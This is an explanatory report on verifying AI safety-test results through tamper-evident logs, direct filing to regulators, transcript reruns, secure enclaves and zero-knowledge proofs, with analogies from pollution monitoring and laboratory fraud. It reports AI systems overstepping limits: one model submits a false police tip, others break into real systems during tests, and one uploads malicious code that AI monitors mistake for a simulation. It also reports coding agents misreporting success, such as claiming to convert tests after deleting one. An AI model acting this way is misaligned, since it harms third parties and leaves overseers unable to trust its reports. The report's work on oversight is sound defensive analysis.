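The most ambitious attempt to close off secret routes comes from arms control. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya imagines an agreement under which rival states, such as the United States and China, must show each other what their AI computers are doing without revealing commercial or military secrets.

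Glass splitters copy the light that carries data between the AI servers and the rest of the network. A simple device called a tap hashes all of this data without interpreting it. The other side receives the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the other side chooses some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data in a sealed computing environment inside the data centre. Each side's computers then rerun the calculations and check them against the rules. Only a short verdict in an agreed format leaves the building.

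An owner fails the check outright if they can't produce the data or if the data they produce have the wrong hash. If the hash matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the two sides investigate.

Cankaya separates the capture of evidence from its evaluation, partly because a tap that only hashes can be simple and impossible to reprogram, which gives hackers little to attack. The separation also allows the evaluation software to be complicated and lets the two sides improve it after the data have been captured, so a cheater has to evade detection by future versions too.

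The separation would be useful for ordinary AI tests too. A tap or relay that has no information about whether an attempt succeeded can't selectively leave out the successes. If the log covers full transcripts as well as verdicts, a regulator can regrade the transcripts when it finds a fault in the grader. A log of verdicts alone would have preserved the misleading Cybench scores but not the refusals that explained them.

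Cankaya's reasoning about deterrence resembles the destruction-cost formula. The taps make cheating more likely to be detected, and also harder, because the owner has to defeat guarded equipment instead of deleting a folder.

Nobody has built the system, and Cankaya presents it as a draft for experts to criticise. It is meant to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent, but this is a goal rather than an estimate. The design requires guards, inspections and control over every cable, because a computer without a tap could run anything. A mismatch may come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flips one bit. The design does not specify how to tell which, so the two sides would need to agree on a method in advance.

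A regulator that oversees a few testing firms probably doesn't need guarded taps unless it seriously suspects that developers and testers are working together. A relay costs much less and stops a tester who acts alone.

### What exists today

Several recent proposals offer signed records for AI systems, but most address the easier part of the problem. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) reduces each event to a fixed number of hashes and a digital signature. A prototype took 28.4 millionths of a second per synthetic event on a single processor core. If each of the 500 attempts produced 100 events, recording the whole test would take about 1.4 seconds, so computing time is no reason to go without a log. Speed wasn't much of an obstacle in 2009 either, when Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second using a log of 80 million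 real system events.

Kao also proves that the records are secure, but the proof against forgery assumes that the attacker doesn't have the signing key. A dishonest tester has it, because the tester signs the records. The "non-equivocation" proof shows only that two different chains can't end in the same fingerprint, so a tester could still show two regulators different chains that end in different fingerprints.

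Two proposals from August 2026 are internet drafts, which expire after six months unless their authors renew or replace them. Both authors work for companies in the field. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) defines a small signed receipt showing that a system allowed or blocked a request to a model. Chueayen lists what the receipt can't establish, including when it was made, whether the named model ran and whether other decisions are missing. A more basic problem for AI testing is that the receipt has no field for the model's answer. Chueayen has published sample receipts for checking software but no measurements.

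The draft by Gomes Marques is closer to what a regulator needs, since it requires a chain and an outside timestamp. It also includes sample cases for checking software. In one, an action has been left out, but the chain still passes verification. Gomes Marques includes this case to show that completeness has to come from how people install the system.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a standard that Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues published in June 2026, is a more mature option. It extends the idea of Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind, including encrypted ones, and lists falsified test results among the threats to software. A tester could register a plan, and later the results, with a service built on this standard and would get a receipt that anyone can check. Birkholz and colleagues write that registration doesn't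 stop a dishonest party from making false statements but does make that party answerable for them.

The software that testers use now offers weaker protection. AISI's Inspect, for example, saves its logs by default in the tester's own folder, where the tester can change or delete them. A short script could hash each finished log file and send the hash to a witness, which would expose any later change. It wouldn't expose a run that the tester deleted before the script hashed its log, so the tester would also have to register the plan and the start of each attempt.

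## What changes when raw results go straight to the regulator?

Under direct filing, the test system sends every prompt, answer, tool call and verdict to storage that the regulator controls, before the tester or developer can edit them. The tester can add to this storage but can't change or delete anything in it. The regulator therefore already has the transcript of every attempt. With a tamper-evident log, the tester keeps the transcripts, so a regulator who asks for one may get only proof that it once existed.

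The tester still writes a report, but the regulator also holds the data that the report describes. If the report gives 10 successes and the record contains 70, the regulator can find the discrepancy by counting. The regulator can also regrade the transcripts without asking the tester for them. As with a log, the record leaves out anything that happened before it began.

### Going through the motions

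In the supplier example, the principal pays 97.6 on average when the supervisor can hide proof for free, and 88 when the supervisor is honest. If the proof reaches the principal as soon as the supervisor finds it, the agent can't pay the supervisor to hide it. The principal can then drop the reward for proof, and the expected cost falls to 88.

The supervisor still chooses whether to inspect. Inspecting costs him 3, and a low-cost agent will pay up to 24 to prevent it, of which he receives 19.2. Direct filing helps here too, because a skipped inspection leaves no record. The principal can pay the supervisor a flat 3 for each inspection on file and fine him 19.2 for each missing one. The expected cost is then 91, compared with 99.1 when the supervisor's only incentive to inspect is a reward for proof.

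But the supervisor might also run a sham inspection that costs him the same 3, looks the same on file and never finds anything. The fine for skipping wouldn't apply, and the agent would pay him as much for the sham as for no inspection at all. The supervisor will refuse only if a real inspection, with its 60 percent chance of finding proof, earns him a reward of 32. That reward also covers the cost of looking, so the principal can drop the flat payment. The expected cost is then 97.6, only 1.5 less than without direct filing.

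Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether the regulator can tell a real test from a sham. An AI test record shows the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools and every prompt, which exposes the crudest shams. A tester who deliberately writes weak prompts is harder to catch, because some honest testers write weak prompts too.

### China's air monitors

China's government tried something close to direct filing with air pollution. From about 2008 to 2012, cities reported their own "Blue Sky Days", according to *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, a set of conference slides. Economists found that the reported figures clustered at the cutoff for a blue sky, a sign of manipulation. In 2012 the environment ministry announced a network of automatic stations. According to *E vs G*, a paper on Chinese environmental policy and company accounts, the stations send their readings in real time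 to the central government and the public, so local officials can no longer pick the cleaner days or hours to report.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) compared reported levels of PM₁₀, particles small enough to inhale, just before and just after 123 cities (654 stations, according to an American Economic Association summary) switched to automatic monitoring. They found the exact date of each switch in news reports. Reported levels rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed there, so the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution that the new system recorded.

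Weather, traffic and factories affect the air, but there is no reason to expect them to change sharply on the day a city automates its monitors. The dates also differed from city to city, so a single national event can't explain the jumps. It is harder to rule out that the new machines gave higher readings than the old ones. However, Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in cities whose air was actually dirtier. Officials' motives could easily produce that pattern, while a difference in equipment has no obvious connection with a city's income.

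The old figures probably did some harm. In the published version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues report that automation led to more online searches for face masks and air filters, which strongly predict purchases. Many people had apparently bought too little protection because they believed the official numbers.

The 35 percent is not a forecast for AI testing, because the cities were reporting on their own air. That makes them more like developers who test their own models than like outside testers. An outside tester might distort its reports less than the cities did, or it might have more ways to distort them.

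Chinese officials also found a way around a later reform, which assigned outside companies to do the monitoring. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, the study that the slides discuss, finds that local authorities then bought from the companies assigned to them. After these purchases, reported pollution fell, and so did enforcement actions against polluting firms near the stations. Such purchases are the kind of favour Tirole expected, since a city can always say that it needed what it bought.

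Sending readings straight to the regulator protects them only after the sensor has taken them. Whoever maintains the sensor can still tamper with it or turn it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examines pollution monitors that shut down at convenient times. In AI testing, the tester similarly controls the prompts, and the developer controls which model answers them.

### The wrong rats

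In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of those done by the country's private laboratories. An FDA expert who visited found problems including incomplete safety data and completely fabricated records, according to *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a history by RQA, a professional body for research quality.

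Monsanto, the laboratory's biggest customer, hired it in 1969 to test PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, on rats for two years. A laboratory assistant later testified that nobody had weighed the animals at some of the required times, and that Paul Wright, who ran the toxicology laboratory, made up the missing weights. Staff replaced dead rats with live ones and didn't record it. In 1975 the laboratory's president sent Monsanto a draft report that called one PCB product "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and the president made the change.

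Wright had joined the laboratory from Monsanto in 1970 and returned to Monsanto in 1972 as its toxicology manager. In 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted him and two former colleagues of fraud, in a case that centred on an antibacterial chemical for soap. Monsanto maintained that he was innocent and paid $1.4 million for his defence.

Direct filing would have stopped some of this. A regulator with the tumour counts could have ignored the change of wording, and scales that transmitted each weight immediately would have left visible gaps where Wright invented numbers. But direct filing would not have revealed the replaced rats, because the scales would have sent accurate weights for the wrong animals. The AI equivalent is a developer who secretly supplies a weaker model for the test.

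American regulators required laboratories to keep their raw data available for inspection rather than file it directly. The FDA surveyed other laboratories, found that the problems weren't confined to one company, and wrote a code called Good Laboratory Practice, which became law in June 1979, as RQA recounts. The code defines raw data as the original records needed to reconstruct a study's report. Staff must write down observations promptly and sign and date them, and anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible and give a reason. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people doing the study, keeps a master schedule of every study in the laboratory. After the study, the raw data go into an archive with a named person in charge, usually for several years. FDA inspectors may examine and copy the data, and the FDA won't consider a study if the laboratory refuses to let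 them in.

These rules keep the evidence in the laboratory and rely on inspectors to look at it. By 1984 the FDA's inspections showed that a large majority of toxicology laboratories complied, and the agency proposed to lighten the burden on them. But fraud didn't disappear. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories, in Texas, over allegedly falsified pesticide data. Craven became the first laboratory to face charges since the rules came in.

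### A row for every patient

For trials on people, the FDA goes further and has companies send it the data on individual patients. Whether a drug appears to work can depend on whether the FDA looks at these data or only at the company's summary.

Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo. Thirty people on the drug drop out because it makes them ill, and 40 of the remaining 70 improve. Ten people on the placebo drop out, and 45 of the remaining 90 improve. The company can truthfully write that 57 percent of patients who completed treatment improved on the drug, compared with 50 percent on the placebo. A statistician with each patient's data can count the dropouts as failures, which gives 40 percent for the drug and 45 percent for the placebo. Someone with only the company's two percentages can't do this calculation and may not know it is needed.

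AI testers decide whether to set aside crashed runs, whether to count refusals as failures, and how much of a task the model has to finish. Each choice may be reasonable, but a regulator with the transcripts can see how much the result depends on it.

The company still compiles the trial data before the FDA sees them, so FDA inspectors visit some of the hospitals and compare patients' records with what the company filed. AI tests could work without these inspections, because the computer that runs the model can send the record directly to the regulator.

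### Seventy-two days in July, August and September

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website to give a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone matching the description. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

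The police already had a copy of the tip when Anthropic called. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. For more than two months, nobody at Anthropic or the police had noticed what was in it.

The case is one of several in Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026). The model was told to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages without logging in, creating accounts or entering personal data. The instructions did not forbid submitting forms, so a search for broken instructions could easily have missed the tip. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases minimal, and nothing suggests that anyone hid this one. But a regulator that received the transcripts would still have to read them to find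 such a case.

In the supplier example, unread proof has much the same effect as missing proof. If the principal notices the proof in the filed data with probability q when the supervisor doesn't mention it, the reward needed for an honest report is 32(1 − q).

| Chance that the principal notices (q) | Reward for pointing out proof | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 97.6 |
| 50 percent | 16 | 92.8 |
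| 90 percent | 3.2 | 89.0 |
| 100 percent | 0 | 88 |

If q is zero, sending the data to the regulator is worth no more than leaving them with the supervisor. The regulator should therefore keep asking the tester to point out anything dangerous in the data, and penalize a tester who leaves something out.

### Who can read it all?

Each of the 400 attempts in the Cybench example could use up to 2.5 million tokens, for a total of one billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to read them. Most attempts stop well short of the limit, but a regulator's staff still could not read every transcript.

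Developers already use AI models to read raw test results. In September 2026, Anthropic described its search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, staff preparing files for METR, the outside investigator, found transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

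One company can screen hundreds of millions of transcripts, and a regulator would have far fewer to deal with. The episode also suggests that filing is itself useful, since having to prepare the transcripts for an outsider led to the discovery of the missing ones.

Outside bodies can do this kind of work too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software for real users. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of the sessions. In one, an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't get to work.

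AI readers can be fooled, however. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents, some missed the worst one, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Those monitors mistook the incident for a simulation because of the model's written reasoning. A regulator would do well to use readers from several companies, and certainly not to rely only on a model made by the developer under test.

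The regulator can also start reading results before a test is over. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model trying to break out of its test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. A regulator with a live feed could run a similar program.

### Secrets and recipes

Developers have good reasons to worry about handing over transcripts. Some show a model's private reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model, and others describe ways around safeguards that the developer hasn't yet blocked. A single archive with every company's records would also be an obvious target for hackers and foreign governments.

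These are stronger arguments against publication than against confidential filing. Anthropic left the affected organisations out of its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but it notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It has also given METR wide access to transcripts for an investigation and allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators. That agreement is voluntary and initially runs for eight weeks, so it cannot replace a legal duty, but it shows that a developer can tolerate an outsider reading its files.

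The risk of theft is harder to address, because governments sometimes lose secrets. The regulator could reduce it by keeping each developer's records on a separate machine in the developer's building, with only the regulator holding the keys and having the right to delete records. The regulator would know if the developer destroyed the machine, and could check any surviving copy against digital fingerprints of the records stored elsewhere.

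Some transcripts are dangerous to hold, such as one containing working instructions for a nerve agent. A regulator can send these to a government laboratory that already handles such material, and keep only the verdict and a fingerprint of the transcript. Many alarming transcripts don't need this treatment. Anthropic, for example, published the transcript of the Claude Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers could build on its analysis.

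### Would developers test less?

If every result goes to the regulator, a developer may avoid tests that might reveal problems. A list of required tests deals with part of this problem, but much useful testing isn't on any list. Researchers try odd prompts, abandon half-finished experiments and test early versions that nobody will release. They may do less of this if an outsider could later quote one strange answer out of context.

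A duty to file everything would also be hard to define. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts included training runs and the logs of AI agents working for other agents, and few of them were safety tests in the ordinary sense. The FDA limits its requirement to trials that a company intends to use to support an application. An AI regulator could require filing for any test that the developer or tester will cite in a safety case, with filing to start before the first attempt, and exempt exploratory work.

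A developer can still explore in private until it knows which test the model will pass. The regulator can narrow this loophole by choosing some of the tests itself. It could also promise not to punish a developer for a danger that the developer found through exploratory work and reported promptly. The public loses something when a careless developer goes unpunished, but the promise is probably still better than a rule under which a developer's safest choice is not to look for dangers.

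### Filing, sealing and sampling

A regulator that doesn't want to receive and read everything has two main alternatives. In a sealed deposit, the encrypted record goes to a custodian, and the regulator opens it only if something goes wrong, such as an accident or an employee complaint. With random sampling, the regulator picks some tests or transcripts after the work is done and reads only those.

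| Design | When the regulator reads | What a dishonest tester can hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Full filing | Before it decides | Nobody notices the finding |
| Sealed deposit | After something goes wrong | Nothing goes wrong for years |
| Random sampling | Before it decides | The sample misses the finding |

The chance of discovery needed to keep the supervisor honest depends on when the principal reads the record. Suppose the supervisor in the supplier example has 50 to lose and gets no reward for proof. If the principal reads the record before paying, a supervisor who is discovered loses his 50, and the agent loses the profit that would have funded the bribe. A 39 percent chance of discovery is then enough. If the principal reads the record only after paying the high price, the agent keeps his profit, and the chance has to be 64 percent.

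The gap is wider for the small testing organisation, which has $20 million to lose and could receive $50 million from the developer. The tester profits from concealment even when discovery is certain if the regulator opens the record only after the model's release. If the regulator reads the record in time to stop the release, a 71 percent chance of discovery removes the expected gain. A sealed deposit is therefore a weak deterrent at these stakes unless the developer also faces a heavy fine. It is still useful for material too sensitive to read routinely, and it lets investigators re-examine old tests with better tools.

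Random sampling, like a spot check for deleted transcripts, works well against a tester who has misreported many results. Reading 20 transcripts from every test is better than reading all the transcripts from a few tests, because every tester then risks being caught. But sampling is nearly useless for finding rare events, such as the four incidents Anthropic found, which involved only seven test runs. If one transcript in 500 contains something alarming, a sample of 20 has a 4 percent chance of including it.

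The designs can also be combined. The most dangerous material could go into a sealed deposit and everything else to the regulator, which would have AI models screen all the transcripts it holds. Its staff would read the transcripts the models flag and a random sample of the rest. If staff read 300 unflagged transcripts and find nothing, the regulator can be about 95 percent confident that the models missed something in fewer than 1 percent of the other unflagged ones. In a test with 500 attempts, the models could still have missed something in four transcripts.

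## Can an outsider rerun an AI test or prove that it was run?

A regulator may hold all 500 transcripts of a test and still not know whether the model wrote them. If the tester replaced 60 successful break-ins with invented failures before filing, the file would still contain 500 transcripts. Someone has to compare the transcripts with the model's actual behavior to find the forgeries.

In an identical rerun, an outsider repeats an attempt with the same model, prompt and settings, and expects exactly the same output. In a statistical rerun, the outsider makes new attempts and checks whether the success rate is close to the reported one. A proof of execution is evidence, produced by the computer that runs the model, that a particular program gave a particular output for a particular input. It can be a signature from secure hardware or a mathematical proof, and checking it doesn't require a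 rerun.

| What someone has to keep | Identical rerun | Statistical rerun | Proof of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Exact copy | Same version | Hash, fixed before the run |
| Prompts, tools, grader version | Exact copy | Exact copy | Hash of each |
| Random seeds | All of them | None | Any that the proof covers |
| Inference software and type of chip | Exact match | Similar | Fixed by the proof system |
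| Test environment | Saved image | Equivalent copy | Inside the proof, or taken on trust |

The weights may be the hardest item to keep available, because developers replace their models often. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI couldn't query the model they were investigating. Public weights don't fully solve the problem. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a check of companies that host the open model Kimi K2, in which some hosts' versions used tools in a way that was only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference version. A rerun on such a host could make it appear that an honest tester had lied.

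### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model produces one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one, usually with some randomness. Fixing the random seed makes the sampler's choices repeatable, and the "greedy" setting removes the randomness by always taking the token with the highest score. Neither guarantees that the same prompt will get the same answer again. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen-3-235B received one prompt 1,000 times under the greedy setting and produced 80 different answers.

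The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

The order changes between runs mainly because a server handles users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, points out that a graphics chip (GPU) that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets the same result every time, down to the last bit. But LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size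 of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The answer to a tester's prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

Different chips and software versions also change the order of the sums. Some large models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only a few parts of the network, and other users' requests can affect which parts. Most of these differences are too small to matter, but when two tokens have nearly the same score, a tiny change can alter which one the model picks, and every later token is then computed from different text.

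### Making the answers repeat

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to replace the routines that add up numbers with slower ones that add them in the same order whatever the batch size. Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, soon offered modes based on this idea.

These modes work only some of the time. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations of them while varying the batch, the way the server split up long prompts, and its reuse of earlier calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, three of the four gave identical scores in every comparison, but with Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches under every kind of variation. Qin and colleagues then built their own engine, also called Vosti, and used computer-checked proofs to show that such variations can't affect its results. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons,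 across seven models. The guarantee holds only for a fixed model, software setup and type of chip, so a regulator would need to match all three.

Repeatable answers also slow a server down. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), the output of a server handling 11 requests at once fell by 56 percent when one of them needed a repeatable answer. A company with millions of customers may not accept this, but the delay is much less of an obstacle for a safety test, which can run on machines set aside for it.

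### Checking an answer without reproducing it

Karvonen and colleagues found a way to check answers without repeating them exactly. The checker takes the finished answer and the random seed, and runs a trusted copy of the model over the text. At each position, the checker works out which token the model would have picked given the preceding text, and compares it with the recorded token. If they differ, the checker measures how far behind the recorded token was. A near tie suggests rounding, while a large gap suggests that something else produced the token.

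More than 98 percent of tokens matched in the tests. A plain rerun would still usually look like a failure, because at 98 percent per token, a 300-token answer would match in full only about once in 430 tries. Checking each token against the recorded text avoids this problem, since one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each. It also takes less time than generating the answer again, because a model can process existing text three to five times faster than it can write new text.

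A regulator could use this method to look for forged transcripts. If a tester replaces a successful command with an invented refusal, the refusal will probably contain tokens that the model would not have picked with that seed.

Several rival methods instead record a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a cheat can write any text, run the model over it and record a valid fingerprint. The fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

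A tester who chooses the seeds can hide results by discarding runs. Suppose a tester wants to report 10 successes in 500 attempts for a model that succeeds 14 percent of the time. The tester can run about 570 attempts with different seeds, throw away 70 of the successes and file the remaining 500. Every filed transcript is genuine and will pass any replay. The regulator should therefore choose the seeds, or derive them from a random number that it announces after the tester has filed a plan.

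### Fourteen in a hundred

A statistical rerun does not require seeds. Suppose the tester reported 10 successes in 500 attempts, and the regulator makes 100 new attempts and gets 14 successes. If the model's success rate were 2 percent, the regulator would expect two successes, and the chance of getting 14 or more would be about one in 70 million.

That figure depends on the reported 2 percent being exact, but an honest tester might have had an unlucky batch. A fairer calculation pools the two sets of results, which gives 24 successes in 600 attempts. If the success rate was the same in both sets, the chance that 14 or more of the 24 would fall among the regulator's 100 attempts is still about one in 390,000.

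Luck is therefore not a serious explanation, but the tester may still have been honest. The regulator may have used better prompts, a newer version of the model, or a grader that accepted answers the tester's grader rejected. A rerun supports an accusation of dishonesty only if it used the same settings as the original test.

Smaller lies are harder to catch this way. If the tester changes only 25 of the 70 successes into failures, the reported result is 45 successes in 500 attempts, or 9 percent. A rerun of 100 attempts that gives 14 successes would not stand out, because honest reports would produce a gap at least that large about 9 percent of the time. The regulator would need about 400 new attempts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the lie, with a 5 percent risk of accusing an honest tester.

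Replaying individual transcripts works better here. The 25 altered transcripts are 5 percent of the 500 in the batch. If the regulator replays 60 transcripts chosen at random, the chance of missing every altered one is roughly 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 5 percent, so the chance of catching at least one is about 95 percent. (Because the batch is small, the actual chance is slightly higher, about 96 percent.) Both figures are well above the 64 percent chance of detection that kept the supervisor in the supplier example honest without a reward.

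The calculation assumes that a replay always detects an altered transcript and never flags a genuine one. If a replay detects only half of the alterations, the 95 percent chance of detection falls to 78 percent. If it wrongly flags one genuine transcript in a hundred, an honest tester has a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 60 replays. A failed replay should therefore be repeated on a different machine before the tester is penalized.

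### When the test involves the outside world

Agent tests on live systems are the hardest to repeat. An agent that breaks into a network may take hundreds of steps, and each command depends on the responses to earlier ones. Websites also change, logins expire, and an administrator may fix the flaw the agent used. Some attempts should not be repeated, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

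A regulator can still check the model's part of the transcript, even if the outside system, such as a website, no longer exists. For each step, the regulator gives the model the recorded history up to that point, including the outside system's responses, and checks whether the model would have written the next command.

But this doesn't verify the outside system's responses. A tester could insert a false message that a server had refused the connection. The model might then give up, and it would do the same in the replay. Such a forgery is easier to detect when the test runs on an isolated copy of a network, because the tester can save an image of the copy before starting. The regulator can then run the recorded commands on the image and see whether the responses match. A test on the open internet has no such image, so the regulator needs the outside system's own records, which may not exist.

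### Back-checks in Gujarat

The best evidence that repeat measurements keep testers honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure factories' pollution. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 473 factories to either the old system or a reformed one. Independent engineers measured the same pollutants again at factories in both groups.

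Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favorable report.

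The reform included random back-checks of the auditors' readings. The regulator also assigned auditors to factories at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and in the second year their pay depended on how accurate their readings were. The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show how much the back-checks would have achieved on their own.

Occasional checks might not have been enough. As in the supplier example, they deter only someone with a lot to lose, and under Gujarat's old system an honest auditor also risked losing a customer.

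### Inside a secure enclave

Every rerun requires access to the model, which developers are reluctant to give. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, offers a way around this. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what is happening inside. The hardware can also sign an attestation, a statement of which program the enclave is running.

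Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for running AI tests in an enclave when the developer and the tester don't trust each other. It works as follows:

1. The tester and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. An enclave starts up from a published software image and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs the image's hash and the public key. The developer and the tester check the signature and confirm that the hash belongs to the image they expected.
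3. The developer encrypts the model and uploads it. The tester does the same with the code and questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them, so neither party sees the other's files.
4. The enclave hashes the model and the test materials, runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs the hashes, and the enclave publishes the score and the attestation in a public log.
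6. Later, a member of the public can use the model through another enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash differs from the tested one. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the model, the prompt and the score.

The developer can also compress the model in an earlier enclave, which publishes signed hashes of both versions. The hashes prove that the compressed version came from the original, but not that it is as capable.

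In the paper's text, the attestation in step 5 also covers the score, but the pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately. Anyone who builds the system should sign the score too, because otherwise someone could attach a different score to a genuine attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the design with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The enclave ran on an ordinary processor (CPU) and needed a version of the model compressed to 4 bits, while the GPU ran the model at 16 bits.

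| | Enclave | Ordinary CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself made little difference to the scores. Its score of 51.4 percent was lower than the GPU's 58.9 percent because of compression and a shorter limit on text length. This gap suggests that testing a compressed model could understate a dangerous ability.

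At the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. The Cybench test, which has a limit of one billion tokens, could cost $58,000 in the enclave and $1,200 on the GPU. At 1.84 tokens a second, a single enclave would take about 17 years to produce that many tokens. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

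Everyone involved has to trust AWS, which both makes the hardware and runs the computers. If AWS signed false attestations, or if someone broke into its enclaves, the published hashes would prove nothing. Researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from several makers, so that readers can rely on whichever maker they trust. But every extra enclave holds a copy of the model and the questions, so one weak enclave is enough to leak them.

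The design also makes it possible to conceal results. Schnabl and colleagues don't try to defend against someone who cuts the connection. If the computer's owner is friendly with the developer and sees a bad score on its way out, they could block it and claim the machine had crashed. To notice this, the regulator needs a record of every run started. Because only one number leaves the enclave, the regulator also can't see why the model failed. In the Cybench case, the refusals behind the low scores would have stayed hidden. The enclave could instead release the full transcripts, encrypted so that only the regulator can read them.

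### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computer did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret parts, such as a model's weights. It relies on mathematics instead of trust in a hardware maker. The developer first publishes a fingerprint that commits it to specific weights. It then expresses the calculation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate values in the same way. Random challenges test whether the values satisfy the equations, and a false calculation almost certainly fails.

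Such a proof is easy to check but takes a lot of computing resources to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) give several reasons in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. AI chips do fast, approximate arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, and these far outnumber the weights. One system needed about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, used one layer at a time, to prove a single training step for a model with 7 billion weights.

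South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the idea to test results. Their software turns a model into equations, runs it on the test questions in the normal way, and later produces a proof for each answer. A further proof can combine these and reveal only the final score. A customer who later suspects that the developer has switched models can challenge the developer to prove that an answer came from the tested one. The largest language model they tried had 250,000 weights, and proving one token took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte file.

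Proofs have since become far faster to produce. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a pass of 4,096 tokens through the 32-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. In the same month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Solberg says can handle a version of Llama 4 Maverick that has 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

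| System | Weights in the model | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' software, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 0.023 seconds |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion | 0.009 seconds |

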